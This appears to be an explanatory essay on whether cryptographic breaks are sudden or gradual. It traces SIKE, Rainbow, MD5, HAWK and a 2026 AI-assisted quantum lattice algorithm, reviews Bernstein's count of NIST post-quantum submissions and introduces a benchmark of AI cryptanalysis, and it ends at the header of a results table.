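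In their withdrawal statement, HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover a key (the search dimension in the first table). Larger keys would have repaired HAWK but made it less efficient. A scheme without a more efficient rival might have survived the same loss of bits, and the record would then show a change of key size instead of a break.

Cryptographers also have to believe an attack before it changes a scheme's label. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that recovers HAWK keys in polynomial time if four assumptions from number theory hold. In theory this is much worse than the attack from Mythos, because longer keys usually don't protect against a polynomial-time attack. Yet HAWK remained a candidate until an attack appeared that had working code and didn't depend on unproven assumptions.

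### The November algorithm

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with the help of unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which pack their entries into polynomials as HAWK does. NIST's encryption standard ML-KEM (the final form of Kyber) and its signature standard ML-DSA both use structured lattices.

The best practical attacks on these standards ignore the lattice's structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new algorithm exploits the structure but gains from it only when the polynomials are extremely long. The standards use polynomials with 256, 512 or 1024 coefficients, and this number is called the degree, n.

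The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, gives the cost as n^O(log n) for lattices of a fixed rank, where the rank is roughly the number of polynomials in each vector. Since n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²), with logarithms to base 2, the bits of security grow with the square of log n. Against an exponential attack they grow in proportion to n itself. The difference is small at first and then enormous, as this example with invented constants shows:

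| Degree n | Exponential attack, 2^(0.3n) | Quasi-polynomial attack, 2^(10(log n)²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 2^307 | 2^1000 |
| 2,048 | 2^614 | 2^1210 |
| 4,096 | 2^1229 | 2^1440 |
| 8,192 | 2^2458 | 2^1690 |
| 16,384 | 2^4915 | 2^1960 |

The new kind of attack is useless at a degree of 1,024 and becomes better than the exponential attack between 4,096 and 8,192. Longer keys are also a much weaker defence against it. Doubling the security from 1,000 bits to 2,000 requires a degree about 18 times as large, whereas doubling the degree is enough against the exponential attack.

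At the sizes in the standards, the attack would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, or about 2^1000. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) attributes this estimate to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 researchers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) attributes the same figure to three reviewers, but as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory. These are different quantities, but 2^1000 of either is out of reach. The observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms to build that many qubits.

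The formula alone doesn't explain such a large number. ML-KEM has a degree of 256, and 256^(log 256) is 256^8, or 2^64. Reaching 2^1000 requires an exponent almost 16 times as large. Part of that factor can come from the constant hidden by the O, and part from the rank, because the cost also grows exponentially in a polynomial of the rank. Aaronson says the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve this.

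The larger versions of ML-KEM keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank from 2 to 3 or 4, which increases the computation the attack needs. The algorithm would do better against a family of schemes that fixed the rank and lengthened the polynomials, but nobody has standardised one.

At these sizes the older attacks still need far less computation, so the new algorithm doesn't reduce the computation needed to break either standard. It does change how security grows with the degree, which surprised specialists. One of the reviewers told NPR that the result was unexpected "as a theoretical matter".

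### What the reviewers concluded

According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, and CIRG published an initial assessment on the day of the release. The group concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". The attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. CIRG advised users to continue moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. It also expects improvements to the attack soon. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group's main open question is whether such improvements could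 ever make the actual standards easier to break.

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, reached a similar conclusion the next day. Its *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes attacks that need quantum computers nobody has built and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy.

In about three days, public reaction went from treating the result as a break to treating it as nothing. On the Friday before the release, Aaronson wrote about a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. On the Sunday, Weis, who co-wrote the HAWK paper, posted a link to CIRG's new website without explanation, and people speculated that AI had broken modern encryption. When the papers appeared, the head of one cryptocurrency company called them a "nothingburger", as The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports. Anthropic's own summary described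 a change of degree. The company said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers support, and still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes available.

Much of the checking is still to come. When Ryan wrote on 1 December, he expected that working out what the result means for the standards would take weeks or months, and NIST had made no statement. Like Anthropic's July attack on seven-round AES, the November algorithm can't be run, so experts have to check it by reading the proofs.

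Earlier, in the summer of 2026, Daniel Simon claimed an even faster quantum algorithm for lattice problems, one that would run in polynomial time. By 15 August three researchers had proved that it could not work because it discards information it needs. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), no repair to Simon's proof could have saved it. Anthropic's claim is better supported, since outside cryptographers read drafts before publication and CIRG treats the attack as real. It is also less isolated than news coverage made it seem. *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a quantum algorithm whose running time grows in the same way, for a problem closely connected to lattices.

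### When a threshold is the right measure

The case for yes-or-no labels is that users face a yes-or-no decision. They either replace a scheme or keep it. Somebody whose messages are safe at 2^182 operations is no safer at 2^288, and somebody whose scheme falls to a 2^40 attack gains almost nothing if the attack takes 2^45 instead. The harm comes when an attacker can run the attack, even if the cost declined smoothly for decades beforehand. On this view the step in the label is no distortion, because it describes the thing that people want to know. (People make the same argument about language-model tests that mark each answer right or wrong.)

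This is a good argument for setting the threshold at the amount of computation attackers can manage. The word "broken" normally refers to the security target, which is much higher and leaves users time to react. If users only need to know whether anybody can run an attack today, the answer for ML-KEM was no on both 29 November and 1 December. Ryan advises people already using the standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also left its guidance unchanged.

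But replacing a scheme takes years, so users also need to know how quickly the work needed to break it is falling. The British guidance allows until 2035 to complete the move to post-quantum schemes. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it when a better attack or a bigger computer becomes available, so a warning on the day of the practical break comes too late for anything that has to stay secret. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. It cited research accelerated by AI, although two days earlier it had told its customers that their data was still safe.

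## Was there earlier progress that accounts of sudden breaks leave out?

Published attacks weakened SHA-1 over fifteen years, and few people describe its end as sudden. For SIKE, Rainbow and MD5, however, a single announcement seemed to make a well-studied scheme breakable on one computer. Accounts that begin with the announcement leave out any earlier progress, so a fair test is to list the computation needed for the best attacks by date and see how much of the drop came before the announcement. Cryptanalysts had published relevant work on all three schemes years earlier, but for SIKE and MD5 that work hadn't reduced the security of the scheme itself by even one bit.

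### SIKE: attacks on its relatives

SIKE lets two people agree on an encryption key. It builds on SIDH, a 2011 method that uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points that can be added to one another. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves this addition. Each user's private key is an isogeny from a public starting curve, and the public key includes the curve it maps to.

The public key also has to show where the isogeny sends two particular points, because otherwise the users couldn't reach a shared secret. An attacker therefore knows more than the two curves. Kutas and Petit (2022), in *Torsion point attacks on ‘SIDH-like’ cryptosystems*, note that most of the cryptanalysis listed on SIKE's website ignored this extra information and considered only the problem of finding an isogeny between two curves. SIKE could be insecure even if that problem is hard.

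An isogeny's size is a whole number called its degree, A. The best general attack searches from both curves until the two searches meet, which takes about √A steps. In SIKEp434, the smallest version, A is 2^216 for one of the users, so the search takes about 2^108 steps.

In 2016, Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti found the first attack that uses the extra points. The attacker sends a victim altered points, watches whether the key exchange succeeds, and learns one bit of the private key each time. With SIKEp434's parameters, recovering the key would take a little over 200 exchanges. SIKE includes a standard defence that detects such tampering, so the attack doesn't work on it.

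A year later, *Faster Algorithms for Isogeny Problems using Torsion Point Images* (Petit, 2017) showed that an attacker who only listens could recover the key in polynomial time. The attack needed one user's isogeny to be far larger than the other's. Nobody had proposed a scheme with sizes that unequal, and SIKE's are about equal.

Somebody then proposed a version for groups, in which each public key reveals more information as the group grows. Its designers estimated that Petit's attack would work only against groups of 400 or more. In 2021, de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues, in *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*, brought this down to six and published working code. Their method gets slower as the group shrinks:

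| Number of users | Cost of the 2021 method | Cost of the general search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or more | polynomial | √A |
| 5 | A^(1/4) | √A |
| 4 | √A | √A |
| 3 | A^(3/4) | √A |
| 2 (as in SIKE) | A | √A |

With two users, the method would need about 2^216 steps against SIKEp434, which is 2^108 times more than the general search. A rigged starting curve would have reduced the work to about 2^86 at SIKE's sizes, but SIKE's curve was not of this kind. De Quehen and colleagues stressed that none of their attacks applied to SIKE. Kutas and Petit wrote the same in their survey, which a journal accepted on 1 June 2022.

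*An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) broke SIKE outright on 30 July 2022. It used the extra points too, but with different mathematics, based on a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about gluing two elliptic curves into a surface. A user of NIST's forum called Doge Protocol (2022) reported the attack that day in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, giving a running time of about 62 minutes for SIKEp434 on one processor core. A later version takes ten minutes. Two days after the release, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, demonstrated the code on a challenge for which Microsoft had offered US$50,000, solving it in less than five minutes.

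| Date | Result | Cost of attacking SIKEp434 or SIDH at the same size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | SIDH proposed | 2^108 steps |
| 2016 | attack with doctored points | unchanged if users check for tampering |
| 2017 | polynomial attack on very lopsided sizes | unchanged |
| 2021 | polynomial attack on groups of six | unchanged |
| July 2022 | polynomial attack on SIKE itself | 62 minutes, or about 2^43 clock cycles |

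The new attack accounted for the entire drop in the work needed to break SIKE. The drop was at least 65 bits, counting each step of the old search as one clock cycle, though a real step takes many. Longer keys added little protection. The general search needs about 2^80 times as much work for the largest version of SIKE as for the smallest, but the new attack took only about 20 times as long.

Cryptanalysts had made a great deal of progress by another measure. The smallest group they could attack in polynomial time fell from 400 users to six and then to two. The amount of computation needed for the best attack didn't reflect this progress, because a new method can improve enormously without changing that amount as long as an older method is still faster.

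The early papers gave some warning. A cautious designer in 2021 could have avoided schemes that reveal extra points, and isogeny schemes that don't reveal them survived the 2022 attack. But nobody could have used these papers to predict when an attack would come, or even how likely one was. The known methods got worse as the two isogenies became closer in size, so a reasonable person could have concluded that the methods had a real limit and that SIKE was beyond it.

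### Rainbow: one paper, three different falls

Rainbow is a signature scheme from 2005 that stacks two layers of an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar. A public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. The signer can find solutions because the private key describes a hidden set of inputs for which all the quadratic expressions are zero.

Cryptanalysts found several attacks in Rainbow's first years and then no new ones between 2008 and 2020. Interest returned when Rainbow's designers entered it in NIST's post-quantum competition. In 2020 one team published a much better algorithm for MinRank, the problem of combining given matrices into one with very few independent rows, and two other researchers showed that an old attack was faster than people had thought. The designers enlarged Rainbow's keys slightly in response.

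That October, Beullens's *Improved cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow* presented two more attacks. One used a MinRank problem that had been in Rainbow's public keys, unnoticed, since 2005. Sixteen months later, his *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) presented a much faster attack. The table gives the number of gates needed to attack the enlarged keys, as exponents of 2. The row for the period before October 2020 adds back the 20, 40 and 55 bits that Beullens says his first attacks removed.

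| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's target | 143 | 207 | 272 |
| Before October 2020 | 147 | 217 | 281 |
| October 2020 | 127 | 177 | 226 |
| February 2022 | 69 | 157 | 206 |
| Share of the total fall in the last step | 74% | 33% | 27% |

At level 1, a large drop in the work needed to break Rainbow followed a smaller one. At the two higher levels, more than half of the drop came in 2020, and the famous paper reduced the work by a further 20 bits. Someone who used level 5 as the example would describe Rainbow's security as eroding gradually.

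The difference comes from how the 2022 attack works. Suppose P is the list of quadratic expressions.

1. The attacker picks a random input x and computes D(y) = P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y). The quadratic terms in y cancel out, so D is linear.
2. At level 1, D sends at least one nonzero vector in the hidden set to zero about once in every 15 tries. When that happens, setting D(y) = 0 supplies one extra linear equation for each quadratic one.
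3. The attacker uses the linear equations to eliminate unknowns and solves the rest. If no solution appears, the attacker starts again with a new x.

The enlarged keys leave 36 unknowns at level 1, 68 at level 3 and 96 at level 5. The smaller level-1 keys from the previous round leave 32. One try against those smaller keys took three hours and 32 minutes on a laptop, and an attack needs about 15 tries on average, or 53 hours. Beullens needed 20 tries, then recovered the rest of the private key in 22 seconds. He estimates that the enlarged level-1 keys require only 2^8 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop.

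Rainbow's users had a usable warning, because the October 2020 attacks already put all three security levels below NIST's targets. The designers' *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (Rainbow Team, 2020) accepts the attacks as sound but also counts the work of moving data in and out of memory, which brings all three levels back above their targets. The designers added that "we are actually more confident that Rainbow will stay secure than before". Critics had predicted that concentrated attention would produce a devastating attack, but the attacks it produced were still exponential and impractical.

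This argument has some merit, since failed attacks are most of the evidence for any scheme's security. But Beullens had just found two new attacks after twelve years without any, which suggested that the gap had come from a lack of attention. He had also rewritten the description of Rainbow to make it easier to attack, and he used the new description in 2022. The rewrite removed no bits, so it doesn't appear in the table.

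The 2020 MinRank algorithm was another contribution of this kind. It didn't threaten Rainbow by itself. The Rainbow Team calculated that, without it, an attack using Beullens's new view of the scheme would have needed more than 2^150 multiplications at level 1. That is about 2^155 gates, while the best attack already known needed 2^147. The 20-bit fall in security in October 2020 therefore required both advances.

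Enlarging the keys also hides earlier progress. By the same arithmetic, the attacks known before October 2020 needed about 2^140 gates against the older level-1 keys, 3 bits under the target. The larger keys raised this to 2^147. A table that lists only the current key sizes therefore omits the progress in attacks that made each increase necessary.

### MD5: eight years' notice

Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. Its fingerprints are 128 bits long, so the generic attack finds a collision in about 2^64 operations. MD5 reads a file in blocks and mixes each one into a 128-bit internal state, which always begins at the same published value. The final state is the fingerprint.

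Researchers found two partial collisions early on. In 1993, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found two different starting states that led to the same final state when mixed with the same block. In 1996, Hans Dobbertin took about ten hours on a personal computer to find two different blocks that led from one starting state to the same final state. This was much closer to a real collision, but he had to choose the starting state, whereas a forger has to use the published one.

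In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced real collisions, which took about an hour to find on a large IBM server. Their method worked from any starting state.

| Date | Result | Cost of a collision in full MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | MD5 published | 2^64 (generic) |
| 1993 | one block, two starting states | unchanged |
| 1996 | two blocks, starting state chosen by the attacker | unchanged |
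| 2004 | real collisions | about 2^39 |
| 2009 | improved method | about 2^16 |

Wang's 2004 result reduced the work needed to find an MD5 collision by 25 bits, which was the entire reduction up to that point. The work fell by another 23 bits over the next five years, so Wang's result accounts for about half of the total reduction by 2009. The later half got much less attention because MD5 was already labelled "broken".

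The partial results were a better warning here than in the other two cases. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of Rivest's company, advised in 1996 that new applications should not rely on MD5 to prevent collisions. Researchers found the first collision eight years later. Many users ignored the advice, and in 2008 researchers could still use an MD5 collision to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for websites.

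The 2004 result may also have been a smaller practical jump than it seemed. Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener had estimated in 1994 that a US$10 million machine could find an MD5 collision by the generic attack in 24 days. A government could have afforded such a machine, though for everyone else the 2004 result was a very large change.

### Precursors of breaks that never came

All three histories start from a known break and work backwards. Anyone who does this will find precursors, since cryptanalysts publish partial attacks on almost every scheme that interests them. Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026) counts 318 works on cryptanalysis in the main public archive for 2024 and 325 for 2025. Very few led to the collapse of a serious scheme.

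Looking back only at broken schemes can make partial attacks seem like stronger warnings than they are. Suppose 10 of 100 schemes eventually fall, and all 10 had earlier suffered a partial attack, but so had 60 of the 90 survivors. Every break had a precursor, yet a partial attack raises the probability that a scheme will fall only slightly, from 10% for a scheme picked at random to 10/70, or 14%.

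One of the two October 2020 attacks on Rainbow also lowered the security of Oil and Vinegar. But the 2022 attacks don't seem to apply to Oil and Vinegar, and Beullens recommends it over Rainbow as older, simpler and harder to attack. If Oil and Vinegar had been broken in 2022, accounts of its decline would now include the 2020 attack.

Failed attacks on lattices make the problem even harder. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have solved a lattice problem closely related to several planned NIST standards. Joseph recounts in *A Close Call* that leading experts studied it for over a week, partly in a shared online chat, before finding a mistake with no easy fix. Keyfactor lists two earlier claimed attacks that also failed, Lior Eldar and Peter Shor's on lattices in 2016 and Claus Schnorr's in 2021 on RSA, the oldest widely used public-key scheme.

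Daniel Simon's July 2026 claim took about two weeks to settle. His algorithm starts from many quantum samples, each with a known label of n bits, and tries to find a hidden number. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed that it uses only about the top third of each label. They then proved that an algorithm of this type that uses so little of each label can guess the last bit of the hidden number only very slightly better than a coin toss, with an advantage that shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/3). If the algorithm did give correct answers, it would need at least about 2^(n/9) steps. Simon posted a revised paper in October, but *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* reports that the three researchers have not withdrawn their result.

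Nine days after Simon's claim appeared, reviewers had found a gap in one step of the proof and an apparent error in another. The experts discussing it still treated the algorithm as possibly correct and couldn't yet tell whether the claim was a breakthrough or a mistake.

Simon and Chen were also working in a line of research that had produced many sound results. In 2004 Oded Regev connected lattice problems to the quantum problem that Simon attacked, and a year later Greg Kuperberg found a faster algorithm for that problem, though it was still far too slow. Later papers tightened the connection, and one from 2026 extended it to the structured lattices behind ML-KEM. If somebody breaks ML-KEM this way in 2030, historians will be able to trace steady progress from 2004 to the break, perhaps counting the two failures as near misses. If nobody ever does, the same papers will be a minor topic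 in quantum computing. Anthropic's November algorithm is another result in this general area, but it doesn't settle which outcome will happen, since it doesn't make the standards easier to attack.

The precursors of the SIKE, Rainbow and MD5 breaks differed from the failures in a way people could have seen at the time. The precursors were correct results about something slightly different from the real scheme, and several came with working code. Chen and Simon claimed far more, and nobody could test their algorithms at a useful size, because that needs a large quantum computer. This is a good reason to trust the modest results more, but not to expect a break from them. Attacks on reduced-round AES are also correct and modest, and the full cipher has remained unbroken for 25 years.

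For a fairer test, researchers would record the precursors before anyone knows the outcome. They could start with Keyfactor's list for the summer of 2026. It includes a faster algorithm for connecting two curves by an isogeny, which reduces the security margin of the signature scheme SQIsign. It also includes a method for telling public keys of the encryption scheme Classic McEliece from random data, and an unconfirmed attack on the encryption itself. None of these gives a practical attack so far.

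### Work that stayed secret

Published papers leave out progress that cryptanalysts kept secret. The best-known example is differential cryptanalysis, which others had discovered privately before Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. Wang's attacks on hash functions use the same basic idea.

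The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, about 16 years before the public did. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, revealed this in 1994. He explained that IBM had kept quiet after talks with the US National Security Agency, because publishing the reasons for DES's design would have disclosed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

A delay like this can make slow progress look like a leap. In a hypothetical case, a secret group works on a cipher with 128 bits of security and removes 4 bits a year. Outsiders publish one small result in year 8, which removes 2 bits. In year 16 the group's work becomes public, and the known security falls from 126 bits to 64. At the outsiders' rate of a quarter of a bit a year, that 62-bit fall would have taken 248 years. It happens only 8 years after their result, so it counts as a large discontinuity of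 240 years under the AI Impacts method, even though no single step removed more than 4 bits.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis because its designers already knew the attack and had built the cipher to withstand it. Biham and Shamir's first version of the attack was faster than trying every key only if DES was cut from 16 rounds to 15 or fewer. In 1992 they extended it to all 16 rounds, but it needed 2^47 chosen messages, far more than anybody could expect to collect. The designers of FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, didn't know the attack. The original FEAL had four rounds, and differential cryptanalysis was faster than trying every key on versions with up to 31. IBM's silence about the method probably made the damage to FEAL look more sudden, because FEAL's designers would have chosen differently if it had been public.

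Biham and Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, which IBM had kept secret, and published their progress from reduced versions of DES to the full cipher over about two years. The public record therefore shows gradual steps even though IBM's own were hidden. The extreme jump in the invented case requires a secret group to release everything at once, or an outsider to match years of secret work in a single paper.

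The secret MD5 attack behind the Flame malware came to light through its use. Flame's makers forged a Microsoft certificate so that Windows accepted their program as an official update, and in 2012 Marc Stevens found traces of an unpublished method in the certificate. Academic researchers had already published their own methods for the same kind of collision, between files with different beginnings, in 2007 and 2009, so the discovery did not reduce the computation needed for the best publicly known attack. How Flame's makers developed their method is unknown, and the certificate preserves only the result of their last step.

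Secrecy on a smaller scale is routine. Beullens told NIST's forum that he had sent the Rainbow team an early version of his 2020 attacks before posting them (Beullens 2020, *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*), and HAWK's designers saw the attack on their scheme in advance. These delays are too short to hide decades of progress. But researchers usually publish when they have a complete result and leave the half-working versions unpublished, so several weeks of gradual improvement enter the record under a single date.

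## What does a count of every submitted scheme show?

SIKE, Rainbow and MD5 are famous because they were broken, so their histories can't show how often schemes are broken or whether most breaks look like theirs. Answering those questions requires following a whole group of schemes from the start. In 2017 NIST posted 69 complete submissions to its post-quantum competition, and in his 2023 paper Bernstein recorded what had happened to each of them by 1 November 2023. Because NIST had fixed this well-known group years earlier, he had little room to try many groups and report the most striking one.

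### Half of the submissions fell

Bernstein calls a submission broken if somebody has publicly shown that its smallest keys are easier to attack than a 128-bit AES key. He judges the 2017 version, ignoring later repairs and mistakes that exist only in the software. If the literature doesn't make clear how much computation an attack needs, he counts the scheme as unbroken. He warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than the ones he reports.

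He compares all 69 submissions with the 48 that nobody had publicly broken by the end of the first round, and with the 28 of those that NIST promoted to the second round in January 2019. The last row of the table covers the 20 unbroken schemes that NIST dropped.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
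| NIST's picks for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken schemes that NIST dropped | 20 | 2 | 10% |

An optimist might have expected at least 90% of each group to be secure. Bernstein calculates that if every scheme had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of 10 or more failures among NIST's 28 picks would be about 1 in 4,000, and the chance of 12 or more among the 48 would be about 1 in 450.

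### A perfect record on the day of the choice

In January 2019 the failure rate of NIST's 28 picks was zero, but a random choice from the 48 would also have had a failure rate of zero. As with eSTREAM, the rate stays at zero only until people publish new attacks, which is one reason Bernstein studies the 2019 choice instead of later ones. The other reason is that the later groups are small. In July 2022 NIST kept four schemes for further study, and one of them, SIKE, was broken a few weeks later. One failure in four is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%.

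Most of the breaks came early. Cryptanalysts broke 21 of the 69 post-quantum submissions, or 30%, in a first round of about 13 months. That is close to Bernstein's estimate of about a third for the first 12 months of the AES competition. Over the next five years or so, cryptanalysts broke 12 of the 48 remaining schemes. A surviving scheme's monthly chance of being broken dropped from nearly 3% to about 0.5%.

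These figures allow an estimate of m, the fraction of hidden flaws that review misses, from real data. The worked example with 1,000 schemes used a made-up value. The first round missed 12 of the 33 known breaks, so m was at least 36%. But ten of those 12 were published in 2020, and Rainbow was broken in February 2022. A review that ran until NIST's choice in July 2022 would have missed only SIKE, or 3%. That figure is less reliable because the count stops only 16 months later.

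Other competitions may have done better. CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that both encrypt data and detect tampering, cut 56 submissions to six over five years. Bernstein, its secretary, wrote in January 2024 that nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of the six in the 59 months since their selection. This is weak evidence, because six schemes that each had a 40% chance of failing would all survive about one time in twenty.

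### Where the broken schemes ended up

Bernstein also lists the estimated cost of the attack on each broken scheme. The estimates come from many papers and don't all use the same units, but grouping them gives a rough picture:

| Cost of the attack | Broken in the first round | Broken later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nothing, or low enough to demonstrate | 14 | 6 |
| 2^35 to 2^64 | 4 | 0 |
| 2^70 to 2^97 | 2 | 6 |
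| 2^121 (7 bits below the target) | 1 | 0 |

For 24 of the 33 schemes, the attack takes no more than about 2^64 operations. One of these attacks, on the signature scheme Picnic, also needs 2^57 signatures, which no attacker could collect. So most of the schemes ended up far below the target rather than a bit or two short, which seems to support the popular picture of a sudden collapse.

Part of this comes from Bernstein's rule for doubtful cases, which filters out small drops in security. An attack on the signature scheme HiMQ-3 reportedly takes about 2^110 operations of a certain kind. Nobody has shown clearly whether that is more or less work than searching for an AES key, so HiMQ-3 counts as unbroken. Lattice attacks improved every year from 2018 to 2023 and may have pushed many submissions below the target, but Bernstein counts only EMBLEM as broken by these general improvements.

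Some of the devastating breaks also had little to do with progress on a hard mathematical problem. BIG QUAKE and Round2 used one hash function for several purposes without separating them, so an attacker could recover the key about as fast as the legitimate user could decrypt. HILA5 was claimed to withstand attackers who send doctored messages, but an attacker could break it with fewer than 6,000 of them. Its designers had already joined with Round2's to produce a new scheme, Round5, which left out the faulty parts of HILA5. Flaws like these do cause a sudden drop in the work needed to break the scheme as written, but designers can often fix them with a small change.

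The bigger problem is that the list shows which schemes failed but not how their security declined. Rainbow and SIKE are both in the top row, but Rainbow's smallest keys lost security in two large steps, sixteen months apart, while SIKE lost all its security in one. The other 31 schemes could have had either kind of history, so a failure rate of 48% is compatible with both smooth and discontinuous progress.

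### The data that would settle it

To measure the jumps, researchers would need a dated record of the resources required to attack each of the 69 schemes. Each record would start at submission, keep the key sizes fixed, and include every improved attack, even those that left the scheme above its security target. It would also have to continue after the designers withdrew the scheme, or slow declines would be missed. Researchers could then calculate what share of each scheme's total loss of security came from its largest single step. If that share was high even for schemes that weakened without breaking, jumps would be a normal part of cryptanalysis, but if it was high only for the well-known breaks, selection would be the better explanation.

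Nobody has this data, and changing units would make it hard to collect. In August 2016, NIST estimated that finding a collision in the hash function SHA-256 takes 2^128 operations. In December, its estimate was 2^146 gates. Only the unit had changed, but a historian who missed that would record a gain of 18 bits in four months. Bernstein and Tung Chou's software CryptAttackTester defines each attack completely, predicts how much computation it needs in one fixed unit, and checks the predictions by running the attack on small problems. Its first release covers only AES-128 and the encryption scheme Classic McEliece.

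The history would also need to record how many hours people spent looking for attacks on each scheme, to distinguish schemes that resisted years of work from those that nobody studied.

### Did promotion attract the attackers?

The schemes NIST picked failed more often than those it dropped: 10 of the 28 it picked failed, compared with 2 of the 20 it dropped. Bernstein compares this with choosing 28 of the 48 schemes at random. Whatever the underlying failure rate, there is less than a 1% chance that at least 10 of the randomly chosen schemes fail and that no more than 12 of the 48 fail in total.

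That figure makes NIST look slightly worse than it should, because it also reflects how unlikely it was to get so few failures in total. A simpler test takes the 12 failures as given, and a random choice would include at least 10 of them about 4% of the time. Both tests assume the failures were independent, and Bernstein warns that they weren't. One paper broke four of NIST's picks, all from one family of code-based schemes, and another broke two picks that were closely related to each other. Counting each family as one scheme leaves 6 failures among 24 picks and 2 among the 20 dropped schemes. A random choice would do at least that badly about 19% of the time, so NIST may simply have been unlucky.

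Bernstein offers two main explanations for the difference, if it is real. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and fast schemes may be weaker. Or the promoted schemes may have failed more often because promotion attracted more attackers.

SIKE and HAWK seem to fit the second explanation, but the short gaps between their promotions and their failures are poor evidence for it. SIKE fell a few weeks after its last promotion, and HAWK less than three months after NIST advanced it, and people remember these two cases partly because of that timing. Of the ten failures among NIST's 2019 picks, only SIKE's came within weeks of a promotion, and NIST had promoted SIKE twice before without a failure soon afterward. The papers that broke the other nine came out a year or more after the January 2019 decision. Promotion could still have played a part, since a good attack can take years to develop.

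People choose their targets by prestige. Willison (2026) quotes a human operator telling Claude Mythos Preview, during its cryptanalysis, to keep going, skip the "low hanging fruit" and find something worth publishing. A break of a scheme that NIST dropped years ago is less likely to be worth publishing.

The organisers of the eSTREAM competition named 10 of the 27 second-phase schemes as the ones they most wanted people to attack. According to Bernstein, F-FCSR, the winner that researchers later broke, wasn't among them. It seems to have survived until the selection partly because the organisers had directed cryptanalysts to other schemes.

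Dropped schemes still get some scrutiny, however, because many are closely related to schemes NIST kept, and an attack on one often works on the other. One paper gives attack figures only for the signature scheme GeMSS, which NIST had promoted, but the same attack applies to Gui and DualModeMS, which NIST had dropped.

In the most extreme version of the attention hypothesis, NIST chose safer schemes, but nobody has noticed because nobody has looked for the flaws in the others. Bernstein shows that the ranking would reverse if cryptanalysts broke six more of the dropped schemes and none of the picks. The failure rate for all 48 would then rise to 37.5%, just above the 36% for NIST's picks. Cryptanalysts could test the hypothesis directly by spending the same effort on every scheme, whether or not NIST promoted it.

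### Two hours for every scheme

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that test. It gave AI models the same time limit on each of 191 cryptanalysis tasks. These include 15 ciphers from the AES competition, 50 hash functions from the SHA-3 competition, 55 ciphers for small devices and 63 post-quantum schemes. The other eight tasks come from outside these competitions. The collection leaves out the competition winners, except for AES.

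For each task, the model gets the scheme's source code and must write a program that attacks it, such as by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and responds only to queries the rules allow. If random guessing would succeed half the time, the attack must win at least 17 of 20 games.

The tasks fall into two tiers. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 schemes for which the researchers knew of no practical attack, apart from four whose attacks are too slow for Tier 1. Since many Tier 2 schemes are probably secure, the models also attack weakened versions of them. The easy versions should take about 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break, the medium versions 2^40 to 2^60, and the hard versions 2^60 to 2^80.

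Weakening a scheme by the right amount is difficult. The best attacks on AES with five, six and seven rounds take roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. An attacker who improved steadily would break five rounds, then six, and then appear to stop making progress.

The table shows the share of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two runs, with two hours per run:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
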